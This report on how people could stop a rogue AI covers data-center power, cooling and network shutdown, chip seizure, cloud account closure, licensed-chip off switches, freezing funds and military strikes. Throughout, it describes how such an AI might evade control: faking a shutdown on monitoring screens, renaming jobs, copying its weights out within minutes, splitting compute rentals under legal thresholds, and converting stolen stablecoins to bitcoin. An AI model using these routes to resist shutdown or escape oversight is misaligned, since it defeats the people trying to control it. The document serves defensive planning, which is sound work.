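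When grid power fails, batteries run the servers until the generators start, usually within a minute. The batteries take over without a command from a person or software because, according to Power Magazine, switching to battery costs nothing and losing a rack of servers is very expensive. An AI inside the building would therefore not need to do anything to survive a grid cut.

Backup power equipment does sometimes fail. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) surveyed 129 respondents on the most common causes of their power-related outages. They named battery systems most often (39%), followed by transfer switches (34%) and generators (28%). Some large AI training sites also have relatively little backup power because their builders copied the cheap, quick-to-build designs of cryptocurrency mines, although newer sites tend to have more. Cutting grid power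 alone might stop such a site, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

Diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running on them needs about 27,000 liters an hour. A road tanker carrying 35,000 liters would supply it for under 80 minutes. Police at the gate could shut the site down by turning tankers away, but it would keep running until its on-site tanks were empty. This method is reliable but slow, and it wouldn't work at sites that generate their own power from a gas pipeline.

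Cutting off cooling works faster. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep circulating 1,000 tonnes of water, 100 megawatts of heat will warm that water by 10°C in about seven minutes. If the pumps stop as well, the chips overheat much sooner. In late 2025, a maintenance mistake stopped the chillers at a CyrusOne data center used by the exchange operator CME, and the outage disrupted trading for 11 hours. Cutting off cooling on purpose is a poor option, though, because some chips may be damaged before they shut down.

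The fiber cables may be the most urgent thing to cut. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, which a large site can easily spare, it takes 80 seconds.

Sending the staff home is the weakest measure. Donnellan and colleagues note that AI training sites already stop and restart their runs repeatedly because components fail. Without technicians to replace the parts, the site would gradually lose capacity, but the people best able to switch it off would no longer be on site.

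### Software commands, hand switches and the power company

A software command is the quickest way to stop an AI that isn't resisting, and it can end one job without stopping the others. It is also the easiest method to defeat, because an AI that controls the job-scheduling software could report that the job has ended and keep running it under another name.

A switch thrown by hand avoids that software if the switch is purely mechanical. Many large breakers have motors that let operators open and close them from a control room, and an AI with access to the building controls could close one again. An electrician can prevent this by disconnecting the motor, or by pulling the breaker out of its cabinet and padlocking it. Emergency power-off buttons also need checking, because while some connect directly to the breakers, others send their signal through a small computer that an intruder can reprogram.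 In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against this type of safety equipment at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

Which breaker people open also matters. Opening the one at the substation cuts off the grid, but the generators then start. The breakers between the batteries and the servers can stop the servers even while the generators and batteries still work. A large site has many of these breakers, so people need more time and an accurate wiring diagram, preferably on paper.

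The power company works from its own control room, so the AI would have to break into a second organization to block the disconnection. Disconnecting the site would also do little harm to other customers. In July, PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes after losing 3,800 megawatts of demand, about three times the IT power of the largest AI site. However, the second wave that morning suggests that dropping one big site could push its neighbors onto backup power. Repair crews would also be in danger, because a line can still be live after the power company has disconnected it. One Virginia data center fed current back into the broken line.

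Texas has gone furthest in making disconnection routine. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to install any equipment they need to cut demand from large new customers before connecting them. It covers customers connected after December 31, 2025 and exempts some critical industrial sites. Before or during a power shortage, the grid operator may tell such customers to cut their use or start their own generators. The law exists to protect the grid, though Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call the requirement a "kill switch". A data center with backup generators could keep its computers running after being disconnected.

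*Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), from ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, gives data centers that share a connection with a power plant 30 minutes to reduce their power use after an instruction. Switching to backup generation counts as compliance.

White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a stricter order from July 2026, under which a planned 260-megawatt AI data center beside a Texas wind farm must disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes. Crusoe, the original developer, objected that such fast shutdowns break hardware and lose data. The regulators treated that as a business risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. This is a useful precedent because anyone ordering an AI site to shut down would hear the same objection. But the order concerns the grid connection,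 and the wider site will also have 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines.

An AI that controls the monitoring screens can also fake a successful shutdown. People would need evidence from outside its reach, such as a handheld voltmeter, the power company's meter or the noise of the fans. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) judges which buildings are operating partly from the blur of moving fans and the vapor above cooling towers in satellite images. This method works from another country, but Epoch had only seven high-resolution images of the site from nearly three years, so confirming a shutdown the same night would require ordering new ones.

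### Isolating a site or powering it down

Cutting a site's network links leaves the servers' working memory intact. That memory holds the running programs, recent instructions and sometimes the keys that unlock encrypted files. Investigators could use it to learn what the AI was doing and whether it had sent its weights anywhere. But the AI also keeps running, so it can erase logs, encrypt the owner's files or tamper with the cooling while investigators work.

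Cutting the power shuts down the servers and wipes their working memory. If the keys to an encrypted drive existed only in that memory, investigators may never be able to read the drive. Logs and model weights already saved to disk survive, so the site still holds a complete copy of the AI, and many servers start up automatically when power returns. Cutting power or network links is therefore only a way to contain the AI until someone wipes or removes the drives.

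People who have time to cut both the network links and the power should cut the network links first. Cutting grid power first warns the AI and leaves it running on batteries and generators, still able to copy itself over the network. But if people can't be sure of finding every connection, they should power down the site as quickly as possible, even though evidence will be lost.

### How quickly sites recover

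Recovery time depends heavily on what went wrong. The Virginia data centers were back on the grid within half an hour because nothing in them had broken. According to Donnellan and colleagues, 55% of the outages that made the news in 2025 ended within 12 hours. A fire can do far more damage. In South Korea in 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government computing facility. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

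Recovering from a hostile intruder also takes much longer than repairing a chiller. After ransomware attacks in 2025, the retailer Marks & Spencer could not sell online for 46 days, and the carmaker Jaguar shut down its manufacturing and dealership systems for five weeks, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion. These attacks hit company networks rather than single data centers, but they are probably a better guide than equipment failures to how long recovering a captured site would take. The owner would have to confirm that every machine was clean before trusting it, and the intruder might know the systems better than the staff did.

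### Electricity as a safety lever

Some people interested in AI safety want governments to prepare energy systems in advance so that power to data centers can be cut. Their best argument is that electrical controls fail for different reasons than software controls do. Even if an AI deceives its monitors and takes over the job scheduler, an electrician could still switch off the power and padlock the switch. An AI that expects this has to secure backup power, fuel and cooperative staff before acting openly, and those preparations take time and might expose it.

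Governments could also use power connections to identify which sites matter, because a company that can rent servers without drawing attention must still ask the power company before connecting 100 megawatts. Texas already requires large new customers to disclose backup generators that can carry at least half their demand. NERC's draft rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at high voltage, so officials would at least know whom to contact in an emergency. Officials could also ask who uses the site, which essential services run there and how to shut it down.

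Some power companies can already order computing customers to use less electricity. Hydro-Québec, the public power company in Quebec, can order cryptocurrency miners to cut their use by 95% at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Miners lose only money when they stop, but a data center may also run software for a hospital or a bank, and the power company can't cut power to the AI without also shutting down the hospital's software. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI itself.

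Power companies also know less about these sites than the plan requires. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that the companies and operators responsible for the grid generally lacked adequate processes for handling computing sites when NERC surveyed them. Power companies are also not equipped to judge whether an AI is dangerous, so someone else would have to decide that and contact them quickly.

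Cutting grid power is enough to shut down a data center only if its backup power is weak, and it does nothing about hacked machines in homes and offices. Disconnection is therefore best treated as one step in a shutdown that also needs people inside the building. Registering sites and testing their shutdown equipment still seems worthwhile, because it costs little and the same information helps in fires and blackouts.

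### The captured data center, hour by hour

Suppose the captured site draws 100 megawatts and has five minutes of battery power and 40 diesel generators with fuel for 48 hours. The AI controls the job scheduler, the monitoring screens and the building controls. The AI's weights take up one terabyte.

At 2:00 a.m. an engineer notices that the power company's meter reads 95 megawatts while the site's screens show 60. The engineer calls the duty manager on a private mobile phone, since the AI may be reading the company's messages. The manager has standing instructions to isolate the site first and investigate later. Without those instructions, a half-hour discussion would leave enough time to send out two full copies of the weights at 10 gigabits per second.

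By 2:10 the manager is calling the network carriers, who can shut off the site's connections from their own equipment. The manager calls them before sending technicians to the cable room because the AI could see the technicians on the security cameras and start copying immediately. The carriers finish at 2:25. Staff then unplug the cables at the site and look for other outside connections, such as the modems that equipment suppliers use for remote maintenance. By 3:00 they have found and disconnected two.

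From 3:00 to 3:45, investigators copy the working memory of a few dozen servers. The AI is still running and may be deleting files, so they keep to a time limit. The AI might also lock the electronic doors, so the staff carry metal keys. If it turns off the cooling, that could ruin expensive chips, but it would also bring forward the shutdown that people want.

At 3:45 four crews start shutting down the generators. Each crew stops ten, at three minutes apiece, and they finish at 4:15. Electricians then open the main breakers by hand and padlock them. The batteries run down, and the servers stop at about 4:20. Staff walk through the halls with voltmeters to confirm that the power is off.

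If the crews had cut grid power at 3:45, before disabling the generators, the generators would have started and kept the site computing until the crews switched them off. The servers would still have stopped by about 4:20, so once the network is disconnected, it makes little difference whether crews cut grid power or disable the generators first. If the crews had cut grid power at 2:10, with the network still connected, the AI would have had a warning and time to escape.

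People now hold the building, but they can't use it yet. At about 10 kilowatts per server, the site has some 10,000 servers. Fifty technicians working around the clock would need about 33 hours to wipe and check them all at ten minutes each, assuming the AI hasn't hidden anything in the small programs that start the machines. The real job would probably take much longer, judging by Jaguar's five weeks. Managers losing money every hour would want to skip some of the checks.

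In the meantime, investigators ask the carriers for records of everything the site sent before 2:25. The AI can't have altered those records without breaking into the carriers as well. But one terabyte may not stand out in the normal traffic of a large data center, and the AI may have had control for weeks before anyone noticed the first sign, the meter reading at 2:00. The company could have its data center back by the end of the month and still not know whether the AI had sent out a copy of itself.

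## Seizing chips and freezing money

People may be able to take back an AI's rented or purchased chips without entering a building. The law doesn't let an AI own property, so it needs a company, a bank account or a human helper to hold property for it. Courts, cloud companies and banks can act against all of these once they discover which ones the AI is using.

### Seizing hardware and servers

Police with a court order can confiscate chips as evidence or as the proceeds of crime. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. In the eight months to May 2025, the network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, so some chips were already abroad.

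An intermediary can slow this process. US officials suspect a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of spying for China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it. Until December 2026, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, denied that anyone had diverted its chips to China. That month he accepted under oath that some had ended up there. Republicans on the committee said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought. Blocking sales to a buyer also doesn't remove the chips it already has.

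Police have more experience with criminals' servers. Many of these servers control botnets, which are networks of hacked computers.

| Target | What the authorities did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot botnet, 2020 | Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 control servers they identified | The botnet kept operating |
| Emotet botnet, 2021 | Police from eight countries took over the control servers and removed the malware from infected machines | Criminals began rebuilding it ten months later, with help from TrickBot |
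| Qakbot botnet, 2023 | The FBI redirected 700,000 infected machines to its own servers, sent them an uninstaller and seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency | New versions appeared within four months |
| LockBit ransomware gang, 2024 | Police took down 34 servers in eight countries and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts | The gang was back online within a week |

In the TrickBot case, Microsoft found 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those. But the few surviving servers were enough to keep the botnet going.

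Police were able to clean up so many machines infected with Emotet and Qakbot because they could send commands through the botnets' own control systems. They couldn't use this method against a group of AI copies that didn't take orders from a central server.

### Closing cloud accounts

Closing a cloud account is much easier than seizing a server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working. Suspending accounts was among the few enforcement methods companies could use immediately, and they already do so routinely.

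A cloud company's billing records also show how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Software can use such signals to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing. An agent that rents chips to run itself also has little to disguise, since thousands of legitimate customers rent chips to run AI models.

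Under "know your customer" rules like those for banks, a cloud company would verify a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. An AI could pass this check with a properly registered company and a real human director, who might believe the boss was a person working remotely. In March 2025, the US Treasury made this easier by exempting companies formed in the United States from reporting their true owners to it.

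Human helpers have defeated identity checks for years. Christina Chapman kept laptops in her Arizona home so that North Korean IT workers would appear to be working from the United States. The scheme used stolen American identities, ran for about three years and earned more than $17 million from over 300 companies. Those companies were checking job applicants, who normally face more questions than people renting servers.

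Even a good check covers only one company's customers, so an AI that is turned away can try another company or rent a small amount from each of several. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a set limit. That would catch a large customer at one company, but not one that splits its work among several companies under different names.

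The newest US rule has the same weakness. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to provide advanced chips for a data center if they know it will rent out a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips. The agent in the rented compute case could rent 1,900 chips for a year. Renting about 630 from each of three companies would keep it below the threshold even if its shell companies were Chinese. The rule doesn't apply at all if the shell companies are registered in, say, Delaware with no foreign parent.

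### Chips that need a renewed license

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorization. This "operating license" would let an authority cut off chips it could no longer reach, such as those smuggled abroad. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank said they would need hardening against determined attackers. It also said countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips.

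Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes in detail how such a chip could work. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control something the chip needs, such as part of its addition circuitry. The license would go through these steps:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot do useful work.
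2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the license, and it works only for that block and that request.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls until a new license arrives.

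To shut down a chip, the authority stops issuing licenses for it. This works even if the chip is in a shielded room with no internet connection, where an "off" signal would never reach it. Ansari describes a milder version from RAND, in which a chip without a license drops to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 1,900 such chips would then do the work of 19.

Refusing a new license wouldn't stop an AI immediately, though. Petrie suggests that licenses should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. An AI could keep computing until its license expired, and it needs only minutes to send a copy of its weights elsewhere. Shorter licenses would stop it sooner but make accidental shutdowns more common.

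The authority also has to know which chips to refuse. The basic design checks whether someone may use a chip, not which program is running on it. Petrie leaves licenses for specific models to future work. If an AI were secretly using a cloud company's chips, the authority would keep renewing the company's licenses until somebody noticed. The company could then close the account itself, so licensing would add little when the compute is rented. It would help more with chips that have been moved to an unknown location.

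To run an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of its security blocks without damaging the circuitry around them. Designers could include many blocks, since ten thousand would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. Attackers might try to disrupt the license check with lasers or sudden voltage changes, or rewire the circuits with an ion beam. They would have to succeed thousands of times on each chip, and the parts are too small for most ion beams to edit. An AI without robots or human helpers couldn't make these physical attacks.

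An AI would do much better to steal the secret key, which would let it issue itself unlimited licenses without touching a chip. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each license and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock everything. An attacker could also permanently disable the chips for everyone by destroying every copy of the key. The authority would therefore need backups in several places, but each backup would give an attacker another chance to steal the key.

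### What exists by late 2026

No law requires an AI chip to have an off switch, and Ansari found in April 2026 that both built-in switches and remote disabling still needed research and development. Some of the underlying technology exists. Nvidia's H100 has built-in keys that can verify which chip it is and whether its internal software is genuine, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

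Using existing chip software would be quicker, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that well-resourced attackers might tamper with it. Ansari cites an estimate from the think tank that purpose-built hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough chips.

Older chips would also remain in use. Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new Nvidia chip had a switch, chips without one would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. But that 4% would be today's chips, and an AI that can run on them now could still run on them then.

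Companies and lawmakers have made more progress on finding chips than on disabling them. Servers at known locations can determine roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen of these servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

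Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data center chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The tool can reveal where a chip is, but Nvidia cannot use it to switch the chip off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

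The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for its annual defense bill in November 2026, would require exporters to use measures such as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose these measures. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The bill also does not call for off switches, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says a draft forbade any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

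Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he now intends to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip. Officials would verify the license before the chip could connect. Foster says Nvidia told him privately that tracking was feasible, although its industry association had called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". He did not report a similar assurance about licensing.

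### Freezing money

An AI that loses its chips can rent more if it still has money. How easily people can freeze that money depends on whether a company controls it.

| Where the money is | Who can freeze it | How the owner can lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank, on its own initiative or under a court order | The bank blocks payments |
| Stablecoin, a digital token usually worth one dollar | The company that issues it | The issuer blocks the address holding the tokens |
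| Bitcoin or ether | Nobody, while the owner holds the secret key | An exchange can freeze coins that the owner deposits there |

Banks can stop a large share of stolen money if someone warns them quickly. In 2023, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop about 3,000 fraudulent transfers worth $758 million, and banks froze $538 million of that, or 71%. Victims had reported most of these cases soon enough for a freeze to be worth trying, so the share for all fraud would be much lower.

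Thefts from two cryptocurrency exchanges, Bybit and Binance, show the difference between money with an issuer and money without one. On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, nearly all of it in ether and related tokens. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Within two weeks, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, the thieves had converted 83% of the money to bitcoin and spread it over nearly 7,000 addresses. Zhou reported in April that 69% of the stolen money was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced, and 4% was frozen.

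The Binance theft of October 29, 2026 was about four times as large. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that two blockchain analysis firms linked it to the same North Korean group, and that the thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer could freeze.

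Speed mattered a great deal. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs said issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). More than three weeks later, the total was only $2.85 billion, about 44% of the $6.43 billion that Elliptic, another analysis firm, counts as stolen.

Some of the later total came from an unusual intervention by the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) describes how the council moved stolen assets without the thieves' key. So a cryptocurrency network can have people with emergency powers even when its users think it has no owner.

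Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by November 22 the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments to hide who paid whom. Another $2.35 billion was still in addresses linked to the theft. Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered, so it is unclear how much of the frozen money counts as recaptured. Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026) adds that some of the frozen addresses did not belong to hackers, so freezing them quickly also affected other people.

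The much higher frozen share at Binance is probably due more to what the thieves took than to better defenses. They took large amounts of stablecoins from Binance and very few from Bybit. An AI that knew this history would first exchange stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, and it could prepare the trades in advance. It could also steal less, since a $6 billion loss gets immediate attention from every issuer and exchange, whereas the victim of a $50 million theft might spend the first hour working out whom to contact.

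An AI would also use the money differently from North Korea, which needs to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary currency or goods and can protect the people who do this. An AI mainly needs computing power, and some sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. Once it has paid a year's rent in advance, freezing its remaining money won't shut off the chips it is renting. But it has to keep dealing with companies that own hardware, and every payment may lead investigators to a machine it is using.

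### The rented compute case, worked through

Suppose the agent steals its $50 million in stablecoins, and the victim takes two hours to alert the issuer. By then the agent has traded $30 million for bitcoin and moved $15 million through an exchange to the bank accounts of three shell companies. The issuer freezes the remaining $5 million.

Each shell company rents about 630 chips from a different cloud company. At $3 per chip per hour, the 1,900 chips cost about $137,000 a day, so the money in the banks would last nearly four months. On day 20, when the agent has spent about $2.7 million, investigators trace a payment to one of the shell companies.

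If the first cloud company closed the account immediately, the agent would notice that it had lost a third of its chips and could start moving its work off the other two companies. Investigators would do better to spend a day or two looking for related accounts, such as those opened in the same week or running the same unusual software. The three companies and the banks could then act at the same moment. Waiting would give the agent up to two more days on top of the 20 it has already had, which matters little unless it is doing something dangerous with the chips.

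If investigators have a 90% chance of finding the agent's account at each company, independently, they have a 73% chance of finding all three accounts. If the agent had used 20 companies, their chance of finding every account would be 12%. But spreading out is risky for the agent. If each new account had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, three accounts would have a 14% chance of raising at least one, and 20 would have a 64% chance. Using many companies would help the agent only if an alarm at one didn't lead investigators to the others.

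If all three companies close the accounts together, they recover every chip in working order without damaging a building or cutting off another customer. The banks freeze the $12 million left after 22 days of rent, which brings the total frozen, including the stablecoins, to about $17 million. The agent still has its $30 million in bitcoin, enough to rent about 1,100 chips for a year.

If the agent had copied its weights elsewhere beforehand, that money could pay to run it again. Storing a one-terabyte file costs about $25 a month. Renting sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, enough to hold the model, would cost about $420,000 a year, so $30 million would keep one copy running for around 70 years. But the stored file can't start itself, so the agent would need a small program still running somewhere, or a human helper, with the key to the bitcoin and instructions for renting chips.

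Investigators should therefore save the contents of the closed accounts before wiping them. Records of outgoing transfers might show where the agent sent its weights, and the storage company could then delete that copy. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, deleting the copy would achieve little, because a helper could download the model again. Investigators would instead need to find the agent's instructions, notes and bitcoin key, which might fit in a single email.

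Investigators could also watch the bitcoin, since anyone can see when coins move between addresses. A payment to a company that rents out chips would be a strong sign that the agent was starting again. But the agent could leave the money alone for years, so they would have to keep watching.

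## Military strikes on data centers

Court orders and requests to the power company work only if somebody carries them out. Armed force becomes relevant when the people with access to the AI's hardware refuse to switch it off, or when people who want to switch it off can't get in.

A data center might be in a country whose government profits from the AI or distrusts the countries asking it to act. Guards might turn electricians away because the AI has paid or deceived them. In a more advanced version of the captured data center case, armed robots could guard the gate. Staff might also lose control of the building's systems, so that doors stay locked and motorized breakers close again after staff open them.

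Most of these problems require much less force than an air strike. Police can overpower a few guards, and software can't stop someone from cutting a cable with an axe. If the AI in the captured data center case had locked the staff out, soldiers could have broken down the doors and followed the same shutdown steps, leaving the company with an intact data center.

Armies could also seize data centers abroad. The Modern War Institute at West Point warns that Russia may come to see AI data centers in northern Europe as targets to attack or seize. But troops would have to hold the building until technicians had wiped every machine. That would amount to an invasion, so a government would probably bomb the site instead.

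### What to hit

The estimates below are rough judgments for a 100-megawatt site on the ground, based on recent strikes and ordinary repair times.

| Target | How long computing stops | Chance of recapture | Harm to people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing halls | Months, or for good | Low | Deaths among any staff inside, fire and smoke |
| Substation only | Not at all for about two days, then days to weeks | High | Neighbors may lose power |
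| Substation and generators | Weeks to months | Fairly high | Fuel fires, and neighbors may lose power |
| Cooling | Weeks to months | Fairly high, with some ruined chips | Low if staff have left |
| Fiber links | Computing continues, but the site is cut off for hours to days | High | Neighbors may lose internet and phone service |

Striking only the substation has the same weakness as cutting off grid power, because the backup generators start. Repair times vary. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and repairs took 27 days. A large transformer that is beyond repair can take more than a year to replace.

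Cooling equipment is the best target for anyone who wants the site back. It often stands outdoors or on the roof, and the chips shut down within minutes of losing cooling. Bombs are a poor way to cut fiber, since the cables are thin and usually buried, so the network links need to be disconnected some other way before the first bomb lands, as they do before a power cut.

A strike may also do more damage than planned. After drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the company reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, fires (Chan, 2026).

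### The Gulf, 2026

Those strikes came on March 1, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

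AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted core computing, storage and database services. Iran struck the Bahrain site again on July 21. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that by August, Iran and the United States had together hit at least five data centers in the region.

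In mid-September, six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring its Bahrain sites and one in the UAE, but it was still working on two others. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that most customers in the UAE had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Customers who had kept all their data in Bahrain lost it. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there spanned several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

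### Ukraine and Russia, 2026

In late September, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, and one attack cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Ukraine responded in October by hitting three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, within four nights. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) puts their combined capacity at about 115 megawatts. Two of the three shut down completely.

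*Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved work to its other sites on the day of the first strike, while traffic on its network fell to about 70% of normal. Failures spread through the day to email, banking and railway services. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that moving the work may have caused some of these failures. After the third strike, Yandex advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its cloud and arranged for three competitors to accept them.

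By November 10, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex could not recover the rest because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and the affected customers had no backups on the platform.

The damage to the AI hardware is less certain. The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Four specialists were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The sites cool their servers with outside air, so fans could have drawn soot across the circuit boards and caused short circuits. But on October 26, Yandex said that none of the supercomputers was damaged and that it had moved all three to new sites,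 according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, but if its account is true, Ukraine shut down the buildings and left the most valuable machines intact. For more than two weeks, outside experts could not tell whether those machines had survived. A government that bombed an AI's data center might be just as unsure whether it needed to strike again.

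Both wars suggest that strikes can put a building out of use for months but are bad at destroying information. An AI with a backup in another region would survive, as Amazon's customers did. It would also know to move its work elsewhere after the first explosion, as Yandex did, so attackers would need to hit every important site at nearly the same time. The targets in both wars were small by AI standards. The three Yandex sites together have less than a tenth of the power capacity of Colossus 2.

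### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries will restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

Suppose one country races to build an AI far more capable than people. If it keeps control of the AI, it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Its rivals have a reason to disable the project in both cases, and a government that expects them to do so has a reason to hold back. The threatened actions form a ladder:

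1. Spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those data centers or power plants.
5. Attacks on many data centers, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks can achieve the same result with less diplomatic fallout. They also doubt that a country could protect its data centers. They argue that data centers above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building underground takes three to five times as long, leaves the site vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and pushes the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

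The events of 2026 support the first point, since much cheaper drones were enough. Those events may also encourage owners to build underground. The UAE is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and a few European companies already run small ones in Cold War shelters.

Deterrence works only if whoever is threatened can stop the project. Once an AI is acting on its own, its government can no longer offer to restrain it. Threats might deter the AI itself if it is trying to keep its hardware, but a threat to bomb one site also gives it a reason to copy itself to others first. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if one powerful AI gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". They are describing an AI that can release bioweapons through hacked robots, so their warning applies less clearly to a weaker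 system that has captured one data center.

The proposal could still help with a partial seizure. A government that knows its rivals may bomb a captured data center has a strong reason to shut the site down itself, quickly and in front of witnesses. But it also has a reason to hide the problem while it tries to fix it. Its choice would probably depend on whether it trusted its rivals to hold back after it admitted losing control. The spying and hacking tools in the first three steps would work against a data center controlled by an AI much as they would against a rival's.

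The idea of bombing data centers is older than MAIM. In March 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike, even if that risked war with a country outside the agreement. He wanted to stop people from creating a dangerous AI. Destroying the building can be enough at that stage, because there is no finished AI to copy elsewhere.

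### Escalation, hidden sites and mistaken targets

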